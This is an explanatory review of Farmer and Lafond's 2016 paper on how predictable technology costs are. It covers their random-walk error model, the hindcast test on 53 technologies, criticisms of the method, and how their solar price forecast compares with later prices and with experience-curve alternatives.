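# Farmer and Lafond (2016), "How predictable is technological progress?"

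## The question and the forecasting model

Technology forecasting estimates how quickly a technology will become cheaper or better. The simplest method is to extend the past trend in cost, but the trend may not last. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (*Research Policy*, 2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who both worked at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford, ask how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They use a simple extrapolation and develop a formula for its likely error after one year, five years or twenty. They then check the formula against the cost histories of 53 technologies.

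A single predicted number (a point forecast) is of little use to somebody planning a power station without an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond instead want a distributional forecast, which gives a probability for each range of outcomes. They also want it to be well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that 95% intervals contain the outcome about 95% of the time. The usual alternative is to ask experts. Farmer and Lafond would still consult them, but they point out that the accuracy of expert forecasts is very hard to assess, and that for several decades forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

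Farmer and Lafond open by comparing coal, nuclear power and solar panels, which shows how differently costs can behave over half a century. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times more expensive since it became commercial in 1956. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330, and since 1980 the decline has averaged around 10% a year. These figures don't show which source gives the cheapest electricity, because coal, a kilowatt-hour and a solar panel are different goods.

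Farmer and Lafond raise the objection that past price trends may not continue, and that over the next twenty years coal could become much cheaper and solar more expensive again. They answer this objection with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only earlier data, and then compared with what followed. Judging whether a hindcast error is large or small requires a theory of how large the errors should be.

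### Costs on a logarithmic scale

The theory starts from Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Other researchers found similar exponential improvement in hard drives, and then, usually at much slower rates, in products that have nothing to do with computing. The generalised Moore's law is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, at a rate specific to that technology. As a formula,

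p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost in year t. (Farmer and Lafond mostly have data on costs and sometimes on prices, and use "cost" for both.) Taking the natural logarithm, y = log p, turns the curve into a straight line:

y(t) = y(0) + μt

The slope μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and it is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. When cost changes slowly, the drift is close to the ordinary percentage change. A drift of −0.10, for example, means a fall of 9.5% a year. The difference is larger when cost changes quickly. Transistors have a drift of −0.50 in the paper's data, which means a fall of 39% a year. A given percentage change is the same size on the log scale whatever the starting cost, so a forecaster can compare errors across a history in which the price has dropped a thousandfold.

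Wright's law, or the experience curve, is a rival hypothesis in which cost depends on production rather than time. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. It goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show when the two laws coincide. If ω is the slope of log cost against log cumulative production, and log cumulative production grows by the same amount r every year, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = ωr. For example, a technology whose cost falls by 20% per doubling (ω of about −0.32) and whose cumulative production grows by 36% a year (r of about 0.31) has a drift of about −0.10. Nobody could tell from its cost history alone which law was at work. A practical advantage of Moore's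 law is that it doesn't require a production forecast.

### Noise that fades and noise that stays

Real costs do not sit on a straight line, and everything in the paper turns on how one describes the departures from it. The traditional choice is the trend-line model, which statisticians call trend-stationary:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is a fresh random deviation each year, with no memory of the last one. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift:

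y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's value is last year's value plus the drift plus a random shock n(t). The standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost is the volatility, K. Applying the rule year after year from the start gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

which matches the trend-line model except that the single deviation has become a sum of every shock so far.

Suppose a shortage of raw material pushes a technology's cost 20% above its trend this year. The trend-line model predicts that cost will return to the old line next year. The random walk model predicts that cost will fall at its usual rate from the new, higher level. Under the random walk, a second shock next year would add to the first.

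This is why the two models imply such different uncertainty about the far future. If the forecaster knows the true slope, the trend-line model's uncertainty is one year's deviation at every horizon. Under the random walk, the shocks accumulate, so the error variance grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. In practice the slope has to be estimated, which reduces the contrast somewhat. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, found that the error variance of both models then eventually grows with the square of the horizon. But the random-walk variance still grows much faster over any horizon a planner would care about. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give formulas for both. With 16 observations, going from one year ahead to ten multiplies the trend-line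 variance by about 1.5 and the random-walk variance by about 15.

Choosing the wrong model can make a trend estimate look much more or much less certain than it is. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks 100 periods long and fitted trend lines to them. The textbook formula gave a standard error for the slope that was about a twelfth of the real spread of the estimates. The opposite mistake, treating data scattered around a true line as a random walk, made the standard error about ten times too large. The cost series in Farmer and Lafond's data are often only 15 or 20 years long, too short for statistical tests to tell the two processes apart. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. The simulations suggest a further reason to prefer it, since wrongly assuming a random walk is the safer mistake for anyone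 mainly worried about false precision.

### The size of the error

The forecaster stands in year t with the last m yearly changes in log cost to hand. That number m is the window, and the number of years ahead, τ, is the horizon. If the random walk is right, the log cost τ years from now will be

y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

The future shocks average zero, so the natural forecast is today's log cost plus the estimated drift, μ̂, times the horizon:

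forecast = y(t) + μ̂τ

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

error = (μ − μ̂)τ + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

So there are two ways to be wrong. Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with variance K². Variances of independent quantities add, so τ future shocks contribute K²τ. The other part comes from the drift. An average of m yearly changes, each with variance K², has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m. Past shocks cause the mistake in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and the total is

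variance of the error = K²A, where A = τ + τ²/m

The two parts are equal when τ = m. When the horizon is shorter than the window, most of the uncertainty comes from future events, so more history would not help much. Not knowing the true drift becomes the larger source of uncertainty when the horizon is longer than the window. With five yearly changes and a horizon of twenty years, A is 20 + 80 = 100, so four fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the drift. Even with an unlimited history, A would still be 20.

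The drift estimate has an odd feature. The average of m successive changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, because everything in between cancels:

μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

The point forecast depends only on the first and last costs in the window. The years between them help to estimate the volatility. If the random walk is right, this is appropriate, since the final cost already contains every earlier shock. But it makes the forecast sensitive to an error in the last data point. With a 16-year window, an error of 0.10 in the latest log cost shifts the starting level by 0.10 and also changes the slope, which moves the ten-year forecast by about 0.16.

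Some numbers may help. Take a technology with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.10, a window of 16 yearly changes and a horizon of ten years, and treat K as known. Then A = 10 + 100/16 = 16.25. The standard deviation of the error is 0.10 × √16.25, or about 0.40. The forecast change in log cost is −1.0, which puts the cost at e^(−1), or 37% of today's. One standard deviation either side of −1.0 gives a range from about 25% to about 55%, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 81%. The chance that the technology will be dearer in ten years than it is now is under 1%. The same technology at other horizons looks like this:

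| Horizon τ (years) | Part of A from future shocks (τ) | Part of A from the drift estimate (τ²/m) | Median cost, as a share of today's | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 90% | 82% to 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.56 | 61% | 47% to 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.25 | 37% | 25% to 55% |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 20% | 11% to 36% |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 14% | 7% to 26% |

The 37% is a median, so the cost is equally likely to end above or below it. The average outcome is a little higher, about 40%, because on an ordinary rather than logarithmic scale, the high outcomes lie further from the median than the low ones. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median partly because, unlike the average, it does not depend on the volatility. Under their model, the average also grows without limit at very long horizons.

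### Unknown volatility, and one yardstick for every technology

The example took K as given, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the same m changes, and the estimate can be badly off when m is small. If the window covers unusually steady years, the estimated volatility K̂ will be too small, and an ordinary forecast error will be large relative to it. Dividing errors by K̂ therefore produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution would.

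The correction is a standard piece of statistics. A normal variable divided by an independent estimate of its own standard deviation follows a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The weight of the tails depends on the degrees of freedom, here m − 1, because one of the m changes is in effect used up in estimating the drift. So

error / (K̂√A) follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom

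The difference is modest with a window of 16. The 95% interval extends 2.13 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, and the ten-year interval in the example widens to between about 16% and 87%. With a window of five, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard deviations each way. The expected squared error, in units of K̂², is A multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 1.15 for a window of 16 and 2 for a window of five. It is infinite at m = 3, so the window must be at least four.

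The right-hand side of that result does not contain the drift, the volatility or the horizon, which makes the theory testable. In the paper's data, the volatility of DRAM, the working memory of computers, is 0.38, and that of American milk is 0.02. An error of 0.38 in forecasting next year's log cost would be ordinary for DRAM but 19 standard deviations for milk. Raw errors are therefore not comparable between the two, nor between horizons of one year and fifteen. Dividing by K̂ removes the difference between technologies, and dividing by √A removes the difference between horizons. If the model is right, thousands of errors from dozens of technologies should then fall on a single curve that the theory specifies in advance. A single cost series of 15 or 20 points is too short to test a forecasting method, but a large collection of them might be enough.

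### Shocks that carry over

In the model so far, each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found signs in their data that a year in which cost fell faster than usual tended to be followed by another. Part of the reason may be that many of the series are yearly averages. Suppose a price stands at 100, jumps to 120 in the middle of a year and stays there. The yearly averages are 100, 110 and 120, so one jump shows up as two rises in successive years. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, had pointed out that averaging a random walk over time makes neighbouring changes correlated even when the underlying ones are not. The effect can be large in practice. When Crawley (2019), in *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation*, corrected for it in a well-known analysis of household income and spending, one of the main estimates rose from 0.05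 to 0.24.

To allow for carry-over, Farmer and Lafond replace the single shock with two terms:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

Here v(t) is a new independent shock with variance σ², and θ, the autocorrelation parameter, is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year's change. This is called an integrated moving average process, or IMA(1,1). The volatility K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, so K² = (1 + θ²)σ². If a price follows a random walk throughout the year, taking yearly averages is enough to produce a θ of about 0.27.

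The forecasting rule stays as it was, today's log cost plus estimated drift times τ. Only the expected error changes. A future shock now moves cost twice, once in full and once more, a year later, by a fraction θ, so its lasting effect is 1 + θ times its size. The shock in the target year is an exception, since it has had no time to carry over, while the latest shock before the forecast still has its second instalment to come. The same double effect runs through the window, which makes the drift estimate less reliable too. Squaring and adding all these contributions gives an error variance of σ²A*, with

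A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

When θ is zero, A* equals A. For a given volatility, the quantity to compare with A is A*/(1 + θ²). Farmer and Lafond settle on a θ of 0.63 after their test. With that value, the quantity in the ten-year example is about 29 instead of 16.25, and the one-standard-deviation range widens from 25–55% of today's cost to 21–63%. The range barely changes one year ahead. It widens more at longer horizons because shocks have time to take full effect.

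The Student t result is now only approximate, because the latest shock affects both the estimated volatility and the forecast error, which the derivation treats as independent. In the paper's simulations, the approximation is excellent for windows above 30 and poor for very short ones. Farmer and Lafond chose this form of autocorrelation mainly for simplicity, and they concede that a slightly different process would be just as plausible for many of their technologies.

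The method depends on an assumption that Farmer and Lafond call bold, which is that every technology follows the same kind of random process and technologies differ only in their drift and volatility. They use a single value of θ for all technologies because the individual series are too short to give a usable estimate for each. Each point forecast uses that technology's own history, so the trend forecast for solar panels does not depend on the trends for milk or memory chips. The other technologies provide evidence that intervals built this way tend to be the right width. The assumption could fail if drifts change over the years as industries mature or run into limits. Farmer and Lafond note that it is easy to construct plausible processes of this sort in which squared errors grow even faster than τ², which would make intervals based on A or A* too narrow at long horizons.

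## The test on past costs of 53 technologies

Most of the cost histories in the test come from the Performance Curve Database. Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute built it from whatever data they could find in research articles, government reports and market research. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used 62 series, each with at least ten years of data, no gaps, and a unit that served the same function throughout. Farmer and Lafond add some other series, such as the cost of sequencing a human genome, and accept a few shorter ones. Where two series covered the same technology, they aimed to keep only the longer or better one, which left 66. A public copy, Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), runs from 1929 to 2013, but most of the series cover only a small part of that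 period. The chemical prices, for example, stop early because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped every series without a statistically significant fall in cost. Their test compares the average yearly change with the volatility and length of the series. A series passes if a technology with no trend would show so large a fall less than 10% of the time. Thirteen failed, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and American maize. Brazilian ethanol failed too because its price was so erratic, even though it fell by about 5% a year.

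The paper's table classes 39 of the remaining 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes aluminium, magnesium and titanium. The other 14 are four kinds of electronic hardware, four energy technologies, three consumer goods, two foods and DNA sequencing. The median data series is 15 years long, and the lengths range from eight years for the sweetener sorbitol to 79 for American milk.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

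These technologies improved at very different speeds. Carbon black, a pigment and tyre filler, became about 1% cheaper a year, while DNA sequencing became 57% cheaper a year. Technologies that improved faster also had larger fluctuations in cost. A straight-line fit gives K = 0.02 − 0.76μ, where K is the volatility and μ is the drift. Its R² is 0.87, so the line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. On this line, a drift of −0.10 corresponds to a volatility of about 0.10, and a drift of −0.50 to about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

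Drift and volatility may be less closely linked than the R² implies. Only five technologies (DNA sequencing, hard drives, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes) have drifts below −0.30. The other 48 lie between −0.01 and −0.12, so the five fast ones largely determine the line. A fit on logarithmic scales, where those five have less influence, gives an R² of 0.73. The selection test also tends to remove technologies with large fluctuations and little improvement, which would weaken the pattern. American maize has a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, about five times what the line would give.

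### Hindcasts and simulated histories

For each hindcast, Farmer and Lafond fit the drift and volatility to the last five yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they have data. Then they move forward a year and repeat. A 15-year series gives nine forecasts from year 6, eight from year 7, and so on down to one from year 14, for a total of 45. The 53 technologies together give 8,212 forecasts. The main results use the 6,391 that extend no more than 20 years ahead, and adding the longer forecasts makes little difference. Farmer and Lafond chose such a short window to get as many forecasts as possible, though they expected longer windows to give better forecasts.

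There is much less evidence here than the number of forecasts suggests. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 and one made in 1981 for 1991 share nine years of future shocks and four of the five changes that set their trends. If one is badly wrong, the other probably will be too. An ordinary significance test would treat the two errors as independent and so greatly overstate the certainty of its result. The error formula also becomes inaccurate for such a short window when shocks carry over from year to year.

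Farmer and Lafond deal with both problems by simulating copies of the whole dataset. For each technology, they generate an artificial history of the same length, with that technology's drift and volatility and a chosen value of the autocorrelation parameter θ. They run the same hindcasts on the artificial histories, record the errors, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how far a dataset of this size and shape would deviate from the theory by chance if the model were true. They can check whether the real errors fall within that spread.

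### How large the errors were

Forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the volatility estimated from its window, square the result, and average over all forecasts at the same horizon. With a window of five and no autocorrelation, the predicted average is 2.4 one year ahead, 60 ten years ahead and 200 twenty years ahead. The observed averages follow a curve of nearly the same shape but about twice as high. Because these errors are squared, intervals from the basic random walk would be too narrow by a factor of about the square root of two, or 1.4.

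Shocks that carry over make errors larger, so Farmer and Lafond looked for the θ that would close the gap between predicted and real errors. They simulated datasets with many values of θ and compared the average errors with the real ones at all 20 horizons. The best match was 0.63. With this value, the real errors one and two years ahead are still larger than predicted, but they fall within the range that covers 95% of the simulations. The agreement at longer horizons is very good. Farmer and Lafond also tried shocks with heavier tails, but those mainly enlarge errors at short horizons and could not explain the gap at long ones.

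Farmer and Lafond next tested the whole distribution of errors. If the model is right, errors rescaled for volatility, horizon and θ should follow the Student t curve. They measured the distance between the real errors and the curve in three ways, and did the same for 10,000 simulated datasets. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that lay further from the curve than the real one, so a very small p-value is evidence against the model.

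| θ | Origin of the value | Predicted squared errors | p-values for the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic random walk | Too small by about a factor of two | Rejected even more strongly than 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Weighted average of estimates from individual series | Somewhat too small one to six years ahead, just acceptable beyond | 0.001, 0.002, 0.011 |
| 0.63 | Chosen to match the size of the errors | Close match, with a slight shortfall one and two years ahead | 0.21, 0.16, 0.20 |

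Forecasts also improved when they used more history. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes and found no point beyond which a longer window made forecasts worse, as would happen if drifts changed often and made old data misleading. Errors fell roughly as they should if each technology's drift and volatility stay constant, and they conclude that a forecaster should use the longest window available. But a window of 16 requires at least 18 years of data, which only 20 of the 53 technologies have, so the comparison between windows is partly a comparison between different sets of technologies. They also tried windows of up to 35, where only five technologies remain, and the results were similar.

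### Is θ a finding or a fit?

Farmer and Lafond's claim of calibration depends on setting θ = 0.63. They chose that value because it matched the size of the forecast errors, then tested the distribution on the same errors. This built in some of the agreement, so p-values of around 0.2 are weaker support than they would be if θ had been fixed in advance. Farmer and Lafond also don't report what share of outcomes fell inside their 95% intervals, which would be the most direct check.

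Farmer and Lafond reply that they estimated only one number from more than 6,000 forecasts, and that it might easily have failed to fit 20 horizons at once. There might have been no θ below 1 that made the predicted errors large enough, because with a long window the formula allows autocorrelation to at most double the squared errors at long horizons, and that happens at θ = 1. The reply is more convincing for the shape of the error curve than for its height, since at medium and long horizons changing θ moves the curve up or down but hardly alters its slope. The match in shape is therefore a fair test of the theory, but the match in height comes mostly from fitting θ.

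The 0.25 has the advantage of not coming from the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond estimated θ for each technology from its full history. Eight of the estimates were at or near 1 or −1, which suggests that the estimation had failed. Of the other 45, 35 were positive, and the mean was 0.27. Yearly averaging would produce the same value in a pure random walk. Weighting the technologies by their number of forecasts gives 0.25, which the distribution test rejects. With a long window and a long horizon, intervals based on 0.25 are only about 12% narrower than those based on 0.63. But the gap between the two values suggests that something besides one-year carry-over, perhaps occasional changes in drift, is enlarging the errors.

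Using θ to adjust the point forecasts raises a similar doubt. The value that gave the smallest errors was 0.26 one year ahead, 0.40 two years ahead and 0.66 ten years ahead. Even the best value improved accuracy by only a few percent. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot establish whether the model correctly describes the process that generates the costs. They would be surprised if every technology had the same θ, but most of the series are too short to tell.

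### Objections in published work

In a follow-up paper, Lafond, Farmer and colleagues applied the same kind of test to experience curves, using 51 of the 53 technologies. They warn that the data probably have "a strong sample bias", because the series come from earlier studies of experience curves and are not a representative sample of products. Researchers presumably wrote more about products that were getting cheaper.

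Lafond and colleagues also tried to choose the autocorrelation parameter of their experience-curve model by matching the forecast errors. The estimate changed with the window and the maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the model is misspecified or that its parameters drift over time. They went back to averaging the estimates from individual series, which gave 0.19 for experience curves and 0.23 for the generalised Moore's law. The value of 0.23 is close to the one that the 2016 test rejected.

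Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the units are another weakness. Television sets became much better, and making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, so a change in price may partly reflect a change in the product. Two of the series do not measure costs. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies*, a copy of the data with its units, lists milk in cows per million pounds and cars in gallons per mile. Lafond and colleagues say that leaving these two out would not severely affect their main results. Nagy and colleagues say the database almost certainly contains significant measurement errors, whose size nobody can determine directly.

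Farmer and Lafond reply that consistent units would very likely improve the forecasts, so their results are a lower bound on how accurate such forecasts can be. They could not restrict the test to clean data, because almost none would have been left. Their argument is plausible where changes in quality act like random noise, but less clearly so where quality rises steadily, because that affects the trend itself. A forecast of the price might still be accurate, but it would understate how fast buyers were getting better value.

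### Objections from the paper's own tables

The selection test uses each technology's whole history, including the years that the hindcasts then treat as unknown. A forecaster halfway through a series could not have known whether it would pass. The test is more likely to exclude technologies that improved for a while and then stalled or reversed, which are cases that simple extrapolation predicts badly. The result can also depend on the period. A 40-year series for primary magnesium, in which costs fell about 4% a year, passed, while a 19-year series for magnesium showed almost no trend and failed. Six of the ten energy series failed, including nuclear power, which matters because Farmer and Lafond later apply the method to energy.

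Farmer and Lafond don't directly answer this objection. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times with a random 26 of the 53 technologies, and the error curve kept its shape. But every subset came from technologies that had already passed selection, so we can't tell from this how the other 13 would have behaved. The omission may not matter much, because the error formula doesn't require costs to fall, and the method could in principle forecast a steady rise just as well. Still, the paper tested calibration only on technologies that turned out to improve, and someone forecasting a new technology doesn't yet know whether it will.

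The evidence is also concentrated in a few long series, because the number of forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length. The six longest series supply 55% of the 6,391 forecasts. Milk alone supplies 1,270, and sorbitol supplies three. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight does not change the results qualitatively.

Equal weighting instead gives the chemicals the most influence, and they are not 39 independent cases. Low-density polyethylene and aluminium each appear twice, despite the effort to remove duplicates. Many of the other chemicals share raw materials and have data from the same years. The simulations generate each technology's history independently. If real chemical prices moved together, chance could push the averages further than it does in the simulations. This would make the rejection of θ = 0.25 less secure, but it would not count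 against 0.63.

Only nine series are long enough for a forecast 20 years ahead, and 54 of the resulting 121 forecasts are for milk. Up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond find no significant tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low. Beyond that, there is some evidence of bias, as costs tended to end up above the forecast, meaning that progress was slower than expected. Farmer and Lafond caution that few technologies reach these horizons, and only 20 series are long enough for a forecast 12 years ahead. Still, cost curves that flatten as technologies mature would produce the same pattern. The selection test should, if anything, have hidden this pattern by removing technologies that had gradually stopped improving.

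Trends can also break suddenly. Farmer and Lafond see several clear breaks in their data but do not model them. They argue that the hindcast errors already include their effects, and that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Intervals fitted to those errors therefore allow for breaks like the ones in the sample, but a technology whose trend changes more sharply could fall well outside them. Breaks can also bring faster progress. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of space launch costs, reports signs that since about 2010 costs have fallen more with each doubling of the cumulative payload sent to orbit than they did before.

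## The solar forecast, later prices and rival methods

To show the method at work, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, the factory-made panels that account for part of the cost of a solar power plant. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and used all 33 yearly changes on record, which gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. They set θ to 0.63, the value they had fitted to the hindcast errors. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15, and the standard deviation of the log price is about 1.03. At three horizons, in 2013 dollars per watt, the formula gives:

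| Year | Median | One-standard-deviation range | 95% interval | Chance of a price above the 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

In the last row, the top of the 95% interval is more than 50 times the bottom. Some of that width comes from solar's own history, because module prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s and raised the estimated volatility. The rest comes from the high value of θ, the only number in the forecast that depends on other technologies. Solar's own price history gives a θ of about 0.05. With θ at zero, the chance of a 2030 price above the 2013 level would be about 1.3%, so a forecaster who looked at solar alone would have put the risk of a price rise at about a quarter of the published figure.

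### When one technology undercuts another

The same formula gives the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another in a given year. Let Z be the log cost of a competitor, C, minus the log cost of solar, S. Solar is cheaper whenever Z is positive. If the two log costs are normal and independent, then Z is normal too, with

mean of Z = (y_C − y_S today) + (μ_C − μ_S)τ

variance of Z = (K_S² + K_C²) · A*/(1 + θ²)

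The probability that solar is cheaper is the share of this normal curve above zero.

Farmer and Lafond compare solar with a hypothetical rival that costs a third as much in 2013 and whose cost, like coal's, has no trend. The starting gap is the logarithm of one third, or −1.10. It shrinks by 0.10 a year, so after 11 years, in 2024, each is equally likely to be cheaper. The rival's volatility doesn't change that date, but it affects how quickly the odds shift. If the rival is as volatile as solar, the chance that solar is cheaper is about 18% after five years and 71% after twenty. It levels off at about 98% in the very long run, because solar's trend over the 33 years of data may have been partly luck. Real rivals may share shocks, such as a rise in the price of steel, which would make the gap between them vary less than the formula implies.

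Farmer and Lafond used a hypothetical rival because they had no consistent history for the other costs of solar electricity, such as installation. Their case against coal was more informal. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power and shows no long-term fall in price. Doubling the efficiency of a typical plant would halve the fuel bill, and solar modules improve by that much in about 7.5 years. They concluded that solar was likely to surpass its competition within 10 to 20 years. In the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs 2025*, Dardour and Zamora (2026) reported that over 90% of new large renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. That figure covers all renewables together, and such comparisons usually leave out the cost of storing power for nights and windless days.

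### How the module forecast has done

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical module price in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. That is about $0.23 a watt in 2013 dollars, close to the 36th percentile of the predicted distribution. The price had fallen by about 12% a year over the decade, faster than the forecast rate of 9.5%.

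The median was a good point forecast. After ten years it was about 30% too high, whereas a forecast of no change would have been 3.5 times too high. The result is much weaker evidence about the intervals, because a single outcome can't establish calibration and the 95% range was wide enough to include a 50% rise in price. With θ set to zero, the outcome would fall near the 32nd percentile, which is just as unremarkable, so the solar result doesn't help settle the doubt about θ.

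Prices have dropped further since then. The *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) by REN21, a renewable-energy policy network, attributes record-low module prices to oversupply. Oversupply lowers prices without lowering production costs, so some of that drop may reverse. From its 2023 level, the price would have to fall by only about 6% a year to reach the median forecast for 2030.

### The extrapolation of solar production

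In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond also projected the growth of solar energy, this time without error bars. Solar supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy and had grown by 42.5% a year over three decades, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. If both rates continued, solar's share would reach 20% after 13.7 years, in 2027.

Solar power will fall far short of that. REN21 counted 2,247 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024, and IRENA reports that the world added more than 500 gigawatts in 2025. If each kilowatt yields about 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year, a typical figure in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, this capacity would produce about 3.3 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly 4% of the useful energy the world consumes. The shortfall would also be large if measured against primary energy, which counts fuel before conversion losses. Capacity grew by about 22%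 in 2025, around half the rate in the extrapolation.

Farmer and Lafond warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and that a similar forecast for nuclear power made in 1980 would have been far too optimistic. They wanted to answer sceptics who thought solar could not grow fast enough to affect the climate, and to compare the past trend with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. But an exponential is an odd choice for a share of the total, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

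Forecasters usually handle such limits with an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. S-curves were the most common growth curve in the studies *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted a family of S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested the forecasts on past data. Their point forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even when made decades ahead and at an early stage of growth. Their median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% interval runs from 18 to 290, a 16-fold range. The 2016 extrapolation gave a single date with no interval, which made it look far more certain than it was.

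### Time or production

Nagy and colleagues ranked several proposed laws by their hindcast errors. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. But the study used trend-line models, which Farmer and Lafond say required ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different horizons.

Lafond and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with shocks that accumulate. In their version of Wright's law,

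y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

where x is log cumulative production, ω is the slope and η is a random shock with variance σ². As before, the error has one part from future shocks and another from the estimated slope:

variance of the error = σ²[τ + (sum of future changes in x)² / (sum of squared past changes in x)]

If log cumulative production grows by the same amount r every year, the second term becomes (rτ)²/(mr²) = τ²/m, as under Moore's law. Only uneven growth in production could make the two laws differ, and cumulative production is a running total that smooths out most of the unevenness. By Lafond and colleagues' approximation, if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only 22% as much as that of production.

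In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues applied Wright's law using the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those of Moore's law across 51 technologies. For solar, they estimated that cost fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. When they assumed that production kept growing at its past rate, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts, with the log price falling by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's.

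Those forecasts should now begin to diverge. If installed capacity is used as a proxy for cumulative production, growth of 22% a year implies that prices will fall by about 7% a year on the same experience curve, compared with 11% at the earlier growth rate. Moore's law implies no slowdown in the price decline. Solar prices over the coming decade should therefore be a better test of the two laws than most of the historical data.

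Lafond and colleagues summarise conflicting results from researchers outside the group. In a 2008 test, Alberth found experience curves far better than a time trend. Funk and Magee, however, described technologies that improved a great deal before much production took place. Magee and others also found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

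The choice between Wright's law and a simple exponential trend matters most for policy. If production drives costs down, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. But production and lower costs could also be correlated because cheaper products sell better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used the Second World War as a natural experiment, since military need rather than low prices drove wartime demand. As Baumgärtner and Farmer summarise the results, stimulating demand did lower prices, but the exponential trend predicted them about as well as Wright's law did. A planner deciding how much to subsidise therefore has some reason to use Wright's law, even though it adds little forecasting accuracy.

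### Experts and energy models

Farmer and Lafond compared their solar forecast only briefly with expert opinion. Individual experts' ranges for the future cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with the paper's range for modules. A 2008 survey by Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked experts how likely modules were to cost less than $0.30 a watt by 2030. Their answers were broadly comparable with the paper's forecast, which implies a probability of about 75%.

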